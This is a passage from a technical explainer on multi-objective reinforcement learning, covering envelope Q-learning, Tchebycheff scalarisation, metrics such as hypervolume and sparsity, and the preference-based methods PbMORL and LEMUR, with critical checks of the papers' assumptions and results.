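Envelope Q-learning usually did well in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In a task called Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, which contain different amounts of six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. Yang and colleagues measured coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the share of the agent's solutions that were optimal with the share of optimal solutions it found. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the scalarised update 0.914. Both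 did worse on a tree with 128 fruits. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, the envelope agent's average weighted score was about twice that of the scalarised agent (321 against 163). Yang and colleagues could not run optimistic linear support on either task, because finding the crossing points became intractable with more than three objectives. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) later combined envelope Q-learning with a learned reward to make PbMORL.

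Reusing experience across weightings can also harm learning. Yang and colleagues pair old steps with random weightings, but some later methods relabel an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a one-legged robot that shuffles forward briefly and falls over. Relabelling treats the trade-off in this shuffle as the one requested. After many such episodes, the network has been trained on only a narrow range of weightings and does badly on the rest. Relabelling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and better in one. A blend of one quarter achieved trade-off and three quarters requested trade-off restored normal performance in 16 of the 19.

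### Generating a policy from the weighting

A single weight-conditioned network has to fit conflicting behaviours into the same parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this with PSL-MORL. It uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. The hypernetwork takes a weighting and produces a policy network for it, which controls the agent. During training, the program draws random weightings, runs the policies they produce, and adjusts the hypernetwork to raise their weighted returns.

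Hypernetworks are unstable to train, so PSL-MORL also trains one ordinary set of policy parameters, θ₁, which all weightings share. The final policy's parameters are (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, where θ₂ is the hypernetwork's output and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer sets for each task. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, removing θ₁ cut the hypervolume, a measure of how good and varied a set of policies is, from 8.63 million to 1.39 million.

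Liu and colleagues compared PSL-MORL with seven other methods on five simulated robots, each with two objectives. PSL-MORL had the highest hypervolume on three robots, but led by less than 1% on two of them. Its lead was large on the third, a four-legged robot, where the runner-up scored 7.48 million. Three older methods did better than PSL-MORL on a hopping robot.

The PSL-MORL paper left envelope Q-learning out of these tests because the method has to compare every available action, which is impossible when a joint can move by any amount. The paper did include it on Fruit Tree Navigation and reported that it found only one policy on the tree with 64 fruits. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage of 0.987 that Yang and colleagues reported for a tree of that size, so it is unclear how much better PSL-MORL is on such tasks.

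### Policies that weighted sums miss

Except for the evolutionary method, all the methods described so far optimise weighted sums, so at best they find a convex coverage set, which for the robot consists of A and C. B is also on the Pareto front, but no weighting ranks it first, because it scores 4 under every weighting, while the better of A and C scores at least 5. On a graph, the front curves inwards between A and C, where B lies.

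*Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test problem, shows the same effect. A submarine must choose between small treasures nearby and larger ones that take longer to reach. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version whose front curves inwards, and 11 weightings did not recover the front. Pareto Q-learning, which stores every undominated return found so far for each state and action, recovered most of it. Hayes and colleagues explain that such methods have so far mostly needed a table with an entry for every state, which limits them to small problems. Yang and colleagues made sure that the front in their version of *Deep Sea Treasure* did not curve inwards, so their good results do not show that envelope Q-learning can handle fronts that do.

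Replacing the weighted sum with a different scalarisation, the *Tchebycheff* function, can also select B. This function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and takes the largest result. The policy with the smallest such value is selected. For the robot, the ideal point is (10, 10), the best available score on each objective. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and C, 3.5 for D and 3 for B, so B is selected.

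In practice, the Tchebycheff function is harder to optimise. On *Deep Sea Treasure* it found several policies that the weighted sums had missed, but not the whole front. According to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026), it often makes training unstable when the policy is a neural network. The paper proposes a smoothed version that moves closer to the exact function when the objectives agree and becomes smoother when they conflict. Of the several scalarisations tested for *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-conditioned policies, a smoothed Tchebycheff function also worked most reliably on fronts with deep dips. But it needs an ideal point, which the agent has to estimate during training.

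### Average return or a single episode

If the operator is willing to randomise, B may seem unnecessary. Tossing a coin between A and C before each delivery gives an average return of (5, 5), which beats B. Choosing A with 70% probability and C otherwise gives (7, 3). Hayes and colleagues cite the general result that, when such mixtures are acceptable, the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to construct the whole Pareto front.

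But no single delivery has a return of (5, 5). Suppose each policy always gives exactly its listed return. A customer who orders once gets either a fast, careless delivery with a return of (10, 0) or a slow, careful one with a return of (0, 10). If the customer scores a delivery by the lower of its two numbers, both of these score 0, while a delivery under B scores 4.

The coin toss therefore has two different values, depending on when we apply the scalarisation u to the return R:

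- Scoring the average return, u(E[R]), gives the lower of 5 and 5, which is 5. The literature calls this *scalarised expected returns*, or SER.
- Averaging the scores, E[u(R)], gives the average of 0 and 0, which is 0. The literature calls this *expected scalarised returns*, or ESR.

SER and ESR always agree when the scalarisation is a weighted sum, but they can favour different policies under other scalarisations. In this example, SER favours the coin and ESR favours B.

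The choice between SER and ESR depends on who experiences the episodes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends SER when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. It recommends ESR when each episode affects a different person, such as a patient who will have only one course of treatment. A delivery company may reasonably care about a robot's average over thousands of trips, although a pedestrian may meet the robot only once. The choice can vary even when one person experiences every episode. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter with flexible working hours, who can make up for late days with early ones, and another who cannot, because he or she pays a fine for each late arrival.

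Training for ESR is more difficult because the best next action can depend on what the agent has already earned. A robot that has earned (4, 0) so far should take care, while one that has earned (0, 4) should hurry, even if both are at the same street corner. Ordinary Q-learning chooses actions based only on the current state, so it would choose the same action for both robots unless the engineer adds the rewards so far to the state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) observes that most published algorithms optimise SER or use weighted sums, so their results may be a poor guide for people who will experience only one episode.

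### Scoring a set of policies

Researchers need to compare the sets that different methods produce, and they mainly use three measures.

*Hypervolume* is the volume of the region between a fixed reference point and the returns of the policies in the set. A larger hypervolume is better. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. From the reference point (−1, −1), A covers 11 × 1, B covers 5 × 5 and C covers 1 × 11. These areas add up to 47, but overlaps add 10 to that total, so the hypervolume is 37.

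*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better. For each objective, we sort the scores and add up the squared gaps between neighbours. We then add the sums for all objectives and divide by the number of policies minus one. The speed scores of A, B and C are 10, 4 and 0. The gaps are 6 and 4, so the sum for speed is 36 + 16 = 52. The sum for care is also 52, so the sparsity is 104 / 2 = 52.

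*Expected utility* is the average score users get when each picks the policy in the set that scores highest under their own scalarisation. Computing it requires an assumption about which scalarisations users have. If all users use weighted sums and every weighting is equally likely, the expected utility of A, B and C is 7.5.

The three measures disagree about which sets are good:

| Set | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Sparsity | Expected utility |
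|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 37 | 316 | 52 | 7.5 |
| A and C | 21 | 300 | 200 | 7.5 |
| B alone | 25 | 196 | undefined | 4 |

Hypervolume depends on the reference point, which researchers can choose arbitrarily. With the reference point at (−1, −1), B alone scores higher than A and C together, but at (−10, −10) it scores much lower. Hypervolume also has no direct meaning for users. Anyone who uses a weighted sum would rather choose between A and C than have only B, yet the first column ranks B higher. In a reservoir experiment by Hayes and colleagues, one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

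A set can score well on sparsity because it lacks variety. Two nearly identical policies have a sparsity close to zero, and adding a useful policy far from them makes the score worse. Adikari and colleagues therefore advise reading sparsity together with hypervolume. Definitions of sparsity also differ. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the distances between neighbouring policies without squaring them, which would give A, B and C a sparsity of about 7.2 instead of 52.

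Expected utility is only as reliable as its assumption about users. In the table, B adds nothing to it because every user is assumed to value policies by a weighted sum of the objectives. If some users cared only about the worst-served objective, B would have a utility of 4 for them, while A and C would have a utility of 0.

The standard definition assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set, but users of a weight-conditioned agent get whatever policy it runs when they enter their weighting. A faulty agent might run C when speed has the higher weight and A when care does. The standard formula would still give it 7.5, although its users would average only 2.5. Bonin and colleagues avoid this by scoring the policy that the agent runs for each weighting.

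Even that correction doesn't show whether the agent responds to the weighting at all. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) used three video games to train a weight-conditioned agent and two agents that ignored the weighting. In a battle-arena game, one of the agents that ignored the weighting scored higher than the weight-conditioned agent on both hypervolume (1.33 against 0.37) and expected utility.

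One proposed test is to run the agent with many weightings and check whether the return on each objective rises with its weight. This is measured by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the return always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. In *Tetris*, the weight-conditioned agent's correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. In *Snake*, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so users who gave it more weight tended to get less of it. A low correlation doesn't always mean the agent is flawed. With three or more objectives, a small increase in one weight can coincide with a large drop in the weight of a related objective, and the return on both may then fall.

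All of these measures rely on estimated returns, which can be noisy or biased. Hayes and colleagues recommend testing every policy again, separately and thoroughly, before a user chooses from the set. Otherwise the user may reject the policy that would have suited them best, or choose one that is worse than estimated.

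## PbMORL: one reward model that answers for any weighting

Envelope Q-learning and the other methods for computing sets of policies start from a known vector reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. In PbMORL, Mu and colleagues learn it from comparisons. For each comparison, the teacher is given a weighting and judges which of two segments is better for someone with those priorities. A single reward model, trained on all the answers, outputs a number for each objective, so it can score behaviour under any weighting, including ones the teacher never saw. Meanwhile, the agent trains a weight-conditioned policy on the learned reward.

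### What each label contains

In ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning, each record consists of two segments and a label. PbMORL adds the weighting under which the teacher judged the pair, so the same two segments can appear several times with different labels. For example, a teacher comparing a fast, slightly careless delivery with a slow, careful one might pick the fast one when speed is weighted at 80% and care at 20%, and the slow one when the weights are reversed.

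A label of 0 or 1 shows which segment the teacher prefers, and 0.5 means no preference. Mu and colleagues use 0.5 both for ties and for pairs the teacher cannot judge, so PbMORL's reward model learns that incomparable segments are equally good. Christiano and colleagues instead discarded pairs that people could not compare.

For each step, the reward model returns a list with one number per objective. Let R₁ and R₂ be the discounted sums of these lists over the two segments. PbMORL applies the weighting w to both sums and puts the results into the Bradley-Terry formula:

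P(teacher prefers segment 1 under w) = e^(w·R₁) / (e^(w·R₁) + e^(w·R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the fast delivery scores 3 points higher than the slow one on the learned speed reward and 2 points lower on the learned care reward. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for care, the weighted difference is 2, and the predicted chance that the teacher picks the fast delivery is 0.88. With the weights reversed, the difference is −1 and the chance is 0.27. The model learns from the teacher's labels by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as a single-reward model.

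### The training loop

The reward model and the policy train together:

1. The agent acts at random for an initial period, then follows its current policy under some weighting. A program stores each step with the vector reward that the current model gives it.
2. Every 500 iterations, the program draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 weightings. The teacher judges every pair under every weighting, which produces 3,000 labels.
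3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit the labels.
4. The program replaces the rewards of all stored steps with the updated model's rewards.
5. The agent continues training on the stored steps with envelope Q-learning, and its new behaviour supplies pairs for the next session.

Early reward models are poor, so without step 4, called *relabelling*, the agent would keep learning from their rewards even after the model had improved. The program also draws its pairs from behaviour close to the current policy's, where the model's accuracy matters most.

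A person would need between two and a half and just over four hours to give the 3,000 labels in one session, at the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Those experiments used 700 human labels for a whole robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. A person could save time by watching each pair once and answering ten questions about it. Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher, so labelling time was not a problem for them. They do not report the total number of labels.

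Their paper also defines the label in two contradictory ways. At first, a label of 0 means the teacher prefers the first segment, but in the description of the scripted teacher, a label of 1 means this. Code that mixed the two definitions would train the agent to do the opposite of what the teacher wanted, and the results show no sign of that.

### How labels separate the objectives

As Adikari and colleagues point out, a label is evidence about only one weighted combination of the objectives. Suppose a teacher whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula sees the two deliveries many times with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and picks the fast one 88% of the time. The weighted difference must then be 2. If a is the difference in speed reward and b is the difference in care reward,

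0.8a + 0.2b = 2.

This is true if a = 3 and b = −2, but also if both are 2, which would make the fast delivery better in every respect. Now suppose the teacher picks the fast delivery 27% of the time with the weights reversed. Then

0.2a + 0.8b = −1,

and only a = 3 and b = −2 satisfy both equations. Six objectives require at least six weightings, none of which is a combination of the others, and ten random weightings will almost always include six that qualify.

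Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so labels on segments of equal length cannot identify a constant added to every step's reward, even with unlimited data. This is harmless when all episodes are equally long, but episodes in *Deep Sea Treasure* vary in length. The true time reward there is −1 at every step, so any two seven-step segments have the same time penalty, and labels on them contain no evidence about it. The penalty can affect the labels only when an episode ends partway through a segment and leaves it shorter. Mu and colleagues do not explain how they treat such segments, although their agent evidently learned that time is penalized.

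The scripted teacher causes a different problem because it never makes a mistake. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it picks the fast delivery every time instead of 88% of the time, so its labels show which segment is better but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a single reward, unlimited labels from a teacher with Bradley-Terry errors, on segments of every length, reveal the reward for every possible step. The same number of labels from a flawless teacher leaves at least the scale of the rewards unknown, and at worst reveals only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

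Varying the weighting can supply much of the missing information. As the weight on speed rises, a flawless teacher switches from the slow delivery to the fast one when gain and loss cancel out. If the differences are 3 and −2, this happens at a weight of 0.4, so the switching point gives the ratio of the two differences. Suppose three segments have the same scores as the robot's policies A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10). The teacher switches from B to A at a speed weight of 0.4, from C to A at 0.5 and from C to B at 0.6. Moving B's score relative to the other two would shift at least one of these points. The labels therefore determine all three scores, apart from a common multiplier and a constant for each objective, neither of which changes the ranking under any weighting. In practice, ten weightings only narrow each switching point to an interval. If one segment is better than another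 on every objective, the teacher never switches between them, and the labels don't reveal the size of the difference.

### Known rewards and an unknown weighting

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study the reverse problem. Their algorithm takes the vector returns as known and estimates a hidden weighting from noisy comparisons. The formula is the same because the prediction depends only on the product w·(R₁ − R₂), and either factor can be the unknown.

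PbMORL needs weightings that vary in enough directions, while Cherukuri and Lala's method needs pairs of behaviours whose returns differ in enough directions. If all the deliveries were equally noisy, for example, the labels would contain no direct evidence about the weight on noise. Cherukuri and Lala warn that this condition may fail when people compare very similar behaviours. Their method also requires labelling errors to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas PbMORL's theorems assume a teacher who makes no errors.

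Cherukuri and Lala's proof supports needing a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε⁴ to estimate the weighting to within an error of ε, where d is the number of objectives. This is a weaker result than the d/ε² they state. The proof requires the measured loss to be accurate to about ε², and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that accuracy. Halving the error would therefore take sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. In a test with a simulated thermostat that balanced energy use against comfort, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 and the average estimates were 0.23 and 0.77.

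Data of this kind cannot determine both the reward and the weighting, because a change in an objective's scale can cancel a change in its weight. PbMORL can learn the reward only because it assumes that the teacher applied exactly the weighting in the question.

### The four assumptions

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems under these assumptions:

1. Under any weighting, any two segments of the same finite length stand in a definite relation: one is better or neither is. These preferences do not depend on which segment comes first, do not change over time and are transitive, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z.
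2. A teacher can report all of these preferences.
3. A true vector reward lies behind them, and the weighted reward for a step never exceeds a fixed bound.
4. The best policy for a weighting is also the best policy for all sufficiently similar weightings.

The first assumption does not guarantee the third, though Mu and colleagues think it makes the third reasonable. A teacher who, at equal weights, wants neither objective neglected might prefer a fast step followed by a careful step to two fast steps, and also to two careful steps. These preferences can be stable and transitive. But no reward function fits them if the value of a segment is the sum of its rewards, because the first preference requires the careful step to have a higher weighted reward than the fast one, and the second requires the opposite.

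The fourth assumption fails for the delivery robot at equal weights, where A and C tie and the slightest change in the weighting puts one of them behind. If the assumption held everywhere, an engineer could move from all speed to all care in tiny steps without changing the policy, so one policy would be best throughout and there would be no trade-off. Mu and colleagues need the assumption only to replace the infinitely many weightings with a finite grid. They could instead assume that each policy worth finding is best over a range of weightings wide enough to contain a grid point.

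### The four theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a procedure that takes a list of policies and, for each weighting in a grid, keeps every policy that no other policy beats. Mu and colleagues prove that all the policies it keeps are on the Pareto front if the segments are long enough. The proof relies on discounting, which makes late rewards count for so little that a long segment is nearly as informative as a complete run. With γ = 0.99, weighted rewards of at most 1 per step and segments whose discounted sums differ by at least 1, their formula requires segments of 528 steps, while their experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps.

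The theorem also has exceptions. If speed has all the weight, the procedure keeps every policy that ties for fastest, even a needlessly careless one. It also compares only a single run of each policy, and in a task that involves chance, a bad policy may have a lucky run.

According to Theorem 2, the same procedure finds the whole front if the front is convex, meaning that every policy on it is best for some weighting. The robot's front is not convex, because B is not best for any weighting.

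Theorem 3 covers fronts of any shape. The teacher compares policies with all the weight on one objective at a time, judging first which is faster and then which is more careful. If one policy wins on every objective, the procedure ranks it above the other. B ranks above D, while A, B and C remain unranked against each other, so the procedure keeps B, which weighted sums would miss. But the procedure only sorts policies it is given and does not train new ones, and most tasks have far too many possible policies to list. The algorithm that Mu and colleagues implemented trains on weighted sums, so Theorem 3 is no reason to expect it to find policies like B.

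Theorem 4 states that if the reward model ranks all pairs of segments as the teacher does under every weighting, the policy with the highest learned return is also the best one for the teacher. This can fail in tasks that involve chance. Suppose a delivery lasts one step, all deliveries are equally careful, and the possible speed scores are 0, 4 and 10. A model that scores them 0, 8 and 10 ranks every pair as the teacher does. Now let the robot choose between a route that always scores 4 and a route that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky route has the higher true average, 5 against 4, but the model gives the safe route 8 and the risky route an average of 5. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that flawless comparisons, which contain only an order, are not enough in environments with chance.

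### Results in five tasks

Mu and colleagues compared PbMORL with an oracle, which used envelope Q-learning on the true rewards. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

| Task | Objectives | Steps per segment | PbMORL against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Sea Treasure* | Treasure, time | 7 | Similar expected utility |
| Fruit Tree | Six nutrients | 6 | Equal expected utility, higher hypervolume |
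| Resource Gathering | Survival, gold, gem | 10 | Near-optimal expected utility, weak hypervolume |
| Energy storage | Cost of electricity, battery life | 10 | Higher expected utility, equal hypervolume |
| Highway driving | Speed, keeping right, no collisions | 3 and 6 | Higher on both |

The Fruit Tree result is good evidence that the method can separate several objectives. Episodes last six steps, so each segment covers a full episode. The labels were enough to learn rewards for all six nutrients.

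PbMORL did less well on Resource Gathering, where the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to bring home gold or a gem, with a 10% risk of dying each time it meets an enemy. The rewards are −1 for death and +1 for each item brought home. Mu and colleagues suggest that the reward model was imprecise in unusual situations because these rewards are so rare. The teacher's labels may also have contributed. If no segment contains both a death and a safe return, a segment with a death is never better than another on any objective, so a flawless teacher never prefers it under any weighting. Such labels show that death is bad but not how bad it is compared with losing the gold, which the agent needs to know to decide whether a 10% risk is worth taking.

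Mu and colleagues designed the energy task themselves. At each of up to 50 steps, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge a storage system, given the stored energy, renewable supply, demand and market price. It loses reward for buying electricity and for discharging, because discharging wears out the system. In the highway task, the agent drives a car among others on three lanes. A three-step segment covers about five seconds of driving.

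### How a learned reward can beat the true one

PbMORL did better than the oracle in the energy and highway tasks, although its labels came from the same true reward that the oracle received directly and so held no extra information about the tasks' goals. The comparison used expected utility, which the oracle was trained to maximise. An oracle with the best policy for every weighting could not have scored lower, so the oracle's training must have fallen short.

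Learned rewards can make training easier. Christiano and colleagues saw the same effect in 2017, when agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 scripted labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was better *shaped*, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that typically leads to high reward later. In the highway task, the true reward penalises a crash only when it happens, but the teacher's label applies to the whole segment, including the risky driving just before the crash. A model trained on many such labels may therefore give risky driving a low reward before any crash happens.

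Mu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why the oracle improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. They attribute this to an early focus on speed that led to collisions, and argue that comparisons avoid the problem because they emphasise which behaviour is better overall instead of absolute rewards. For the energy task, they suggest that random, complicated dynamics made the true rewards hard to optimise directly. They did not test either explanation, for example by giving the oracle a reshaped version of the true reward. Highway training also stopped after 200,000 steps. The results therefore show that PbMORL learned better within the time allowed, but not that preferences describe these tasks better than the true rewards do.

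### Judging at "30 percent speed, 70 percent care"

A scripted teacher answers such a question by multiplying the two true scores by 0.3 and 0.7 and adding the results. A person would first need units for speed and care, which the question does not specify. Suppose one delivery is a minute faster than another but involves one more near miss. If the person counts speed in minutes, the faster delivery gains 0.3 for speed and loses 0.7 for the near miss, so they will pick the slower one. If they count in seconds, the gain is 18, so they will pick the faster one.

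Research on decision-making gives little reason to expect people to settle on a sensible scale without instructions. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments on how people set weights when every attribute is scored from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best. If the prices of the cars on offer differ by $200 instead of $2,000, the weight on price should fall to a tenth, but people usually adjust far too little. On an index where 1 is the full adjustment and 0 is none, a 1995 study by Fischer found 0.12 when people stated importance directly and 0.63 to 0.78 when they traded one attribute against another. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts also base weights on importance alone. This evidence is indirect, because the people in these experiments were choosing weights rather than applying someone else's, but it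 suggests that a teacher would read "70 percent care" as "care matters more", however much or little the two clips differed in care.

Monat recommends fixed scales whose ends represent the best and worst outcomes the decision-maker can imagine or has experienced. If a designer gave a teacher such scales for speed and care, the teacher would have to score both clips on both scales and calculate the weighted sums. The designer would no longer need the comparison once they had those scores.

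Asking which delivery was faster and which was more careful, as in Theorem 3, is much easier, but the designer can't learn the exchange rate between speed and care from the answers. That takes questions with mixed weightings, which people can answer only if they already have a rate in mind. The designer could instead ask teachers to judge on behalf of a customer in a hurry, but would then have to guess which weights describe that customer.

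Mu and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that people can compare behaviours when they focus on one objective but often struggle to rank them all, and they accept that some of their assumptions may fail in practice. For preferences that are not transitive, they propose ranking methods from other work on preference learning. If the other conditions on preferences fail, they suggest combining preferences from several sources. They also suggest choosing the most informative questions so the teacher has fewer to answer. These remedies could reduce the number of labels needed and the damage from inconsistent ones, but they would not give a teacher a common scale.

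In an appendix, Mu and colleagues also propose PbMORL as a way to handle disagreement between annotators. If some annotators prefer assertive driving and others prefer cautious driving, the method could treat them as one teacher answering under different weightings. This would work only if each annotator's weighting were known. When Adikari and colleagues later tested PbMORL with conflicting teachers, its single reward model had to average their labels.

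## LEMUR: a reward model for each teacher and six policies to choose from

PbMORL treats everyone who answers its questions as a single teacher. LEMUR, which Adikari and colleagues published in July 2026, learns a separate reward model for each teacher, so it does not merge their disagreements into one compromise reward. It then trains six policies that balance the teachers differently, and the people the agent serves choose among them. Separate models also suit teachers with different expertise. Most operators can see whether a robot grasped an object, but judging how stable the grasp was, or how much wear it will cause over time, takes an expert.

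### Three kinds of weight

LEMUR involves three lists of weights that are easy to confuse. Suppose its teachers are the two neighbours who both value speed and care. The first gives speed a weight of 0.8 and care a weight of 0.2, while the second gives speed 0.3 and care 0.7.

| Name | What it weighs | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher profile | Speed against care, for one teacher | Fixed in advance | 0.8 and 0.2 for the first neighbour |
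| Query weight | Speed against care, for one question | A random draw close to the teacher's profile | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Policy weight | One teacher against the other, for one policy | The training program | 0.6 for the first neighbour, 0.4 for the second |

The policy weights never come from feedback. The labels are evidence of what each teacher wants, but not of how much one teacher should count relative to the other. The program initially spreads the six policy weightings evenly, from all the weight on one teacher to all the weight on the other, and later shifts them according to how the policies perform.

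The robot's policies A, B, C and D are worth 8, 4, 2 and 3 to the first neighbour and 3, 4, 7 and 3 to the second. With a policy weight of w on the first neighbour, A scores 8w + 3(1 − w) and C scores 2w + 7(1 − w). A scores highest when w is above 0.4, and C scores highest when it is below. B never scores highest, so LEMUR would miss it, like other methods that train on weighted sums.

Each policy weighting also implies a weighting of speed against care. If the neighbours count equally, speed has a weight of 0.55, halfway between 0.8 and 0.3. LEMUR can reach any speed weight from 0.3 to 0.8 by changing the policy weights, but none outside that range. Neither neighbour would want a policy from outside it, but this limit means that the variety in the set depends on how much the teachers' preferences differ.

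### Exploration, questions and training

In its first stage, before anyone gives feedback, LEMUR rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, because an agent that acts at random sees little of its environment and its segments give a teacher little to judge. The reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. Exploration lasts between 50,000 and 100,000 steps, depending on the environment.

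In the second stage, each teacher answers between 200 and 500 questions per session. For each question, the program picks two 50-step segments at random and draws a query weight from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the teacher's profile. This distribution is a standard way to generate random weightings. If the profile is 0.6 and 0.4, about two draws in three give the first component a weight between 0.51 and 0.69. A scripted teacher then chooses the segment that is better under the query weight.

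Each teacher's reward model learns only from that teacher's labels, using the same formula as PbMORL. It is a small network that outputs one number per reward component, here speed and care. The sum of these numbers, weighted by the teacher's profile, is a single reward for that teacher, which becomes one part of the agent's vector reward.

As in PbMORL, the query weights vary to separate the components. They do this less well here because they stay near the profile, but the agent only uses the reward at the profile.

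In the third stage, six policies train side by side. The training algorithm comes from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, which splits a multi-objective problem into several single-objective ones and shares information between those with similar weightings. Each policy learns by soft actor-critic, which can handle continuous movements and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. All six policies store their steps in a shared replay buffer and learn from everything in it, so a step from a fast policy can also train a more careful one.

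The second and third stages then alternate. After each round of questions, the program updates the reward models and relabels all stored steps, as in PbMORL. A full run takes three to five hours on one graphics processor.

A possible weakness of this loop is that, unlike in PbMORL, teachers judge only segments from the initial exploration, even late in training, so they never see what the trained policies do. The *Pong* agent that kept up endless rallies had also learned only from early comparisons. LEMUR's results suggest, though, that its exploration was broad enough for these tasks.

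### How much the teachers disagree

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR in four simulated environments, each with two scripted teachers.

| Environment | Reward components | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, a landing spacecraft | Progress to the pad, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
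| Cheetah, a running robot | Forward speed, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| MetaWorld, an arm closing a drawer | Task progress, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The profiles do not always match the paper's descriptions of the teachers. In LunarLander, both teachers give progress a weight of 0.6 and landing a weight of 0.05, and they differ only over which engine should save fuel, although the paper says teacher A wants precise, stable landings and teacher B wants to save fuel. In Hopper, teacher B gives the most weight to jumping high, even though the paper describes it as preferring a slow, efficient gait.

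The conflict on Cheetah is also milder than it looks from the weights, because the points gained for speed far exceed those lost for effort. One policy that Adikari and colleagues tested there had a return of 2,332 for teacher A and 1,485 for teacher B. Given the two profiles, it must have gained about 4,025 points for speed and lost about 208 for effort before weighting. After weighting, teacher B, who is meant to favour calm movement, gained 1,610 for speed and lost only 125 for effort. Even with weights of 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for effort, this teacher would prefer the fast policy to standing still. Most of the additional tests of LEMUR use Cheetah, so they may show little about serious disagreements.

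### The five baselines

The paper compares LEMUR with five other ways of dealing with conflicting feedback:

- *Pooled labels* trains one reward model on everyone's answers, then one policy.
- *Averaged rewards* learns a reward model for each teacher, as LEMUR does, but trains one policy on the average of their rewards.
- *MORAL*, a method from 2022, infers each teacher's reward from expert demonstrations, learns one weighting over them and trains one policy.
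- *PbMORL* pools the labels in one vector reward model and trains six policies.
- *FPbRL* learns a vector reward and trains one policy with a fairness rule that favours the worst-served teacher. The comparison uses its 2023 version; Siddique et al. (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present the journal version.

All the methods were trained for the same number of steps, and all except MORAL received the same number of labels. MORAL had demonstrations from experts trained on the true rewards, plus 5,000 questions of its own. The oracle was the LEMUR agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

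In every environment, LEMUR's returns came closest to the oracle's for both teachers. Pooling labels and averaging rewards led to almost no progress anywhere. On Hopper, MORAL improved early and then steadily declined. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to its fixed reward models, which had not been trained on the behaviour the policy reached as it changed. FPbRL earned reasonable returns only on MetaWorld, and even there it did not close the drawer.

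### One score per teacher, possibly from different policies

These comparisons depend on how the paper scores a set of policies. After every three training episodes, Adikari and colleagues record each teacher's best true return over the last nine episodes. LEMUR's episodes come from six policies, so the best returns for teachers A and B may come from different policies.

Suppose LEMUR has learned policies A and C. Under the rule, the first neighbour scores 8, from A, and the second scores 7, from C, although neither policy gives both neighbours these scores. A method that trains one policy on the average of the neighbours' rewards would learn A and score 8 and 3. On a chart, LEMUR would look far better for the second neighbour, even though the only difference is that it also learned C.

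The rule is reasonable if each neighbour has a robot, because each can then run the policy that suits them. If they share a robot, they must agree on a single policy and cannot have 8 and 7 together. The comparison with PbMORL is more even because both methods have six policies, while each of the other four baselines has only one policy to satisfy both teachers. Taking the best of several episodes also favours lucky runs, although this applies to every method.

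A further test on Cheetah avoids the main problem by requiring both teachers' returns to come from the same run. It combines the returns into a welfare score that gives the worse-off teacher twice the weight, then compares the best run from each set. LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL 3,313, with standard deviations of 412 and 929 over five runs. This is better evidence than the main results that LEMUR finds a good compromise, but it covers only one environment, where the teachers' preferences are similar.

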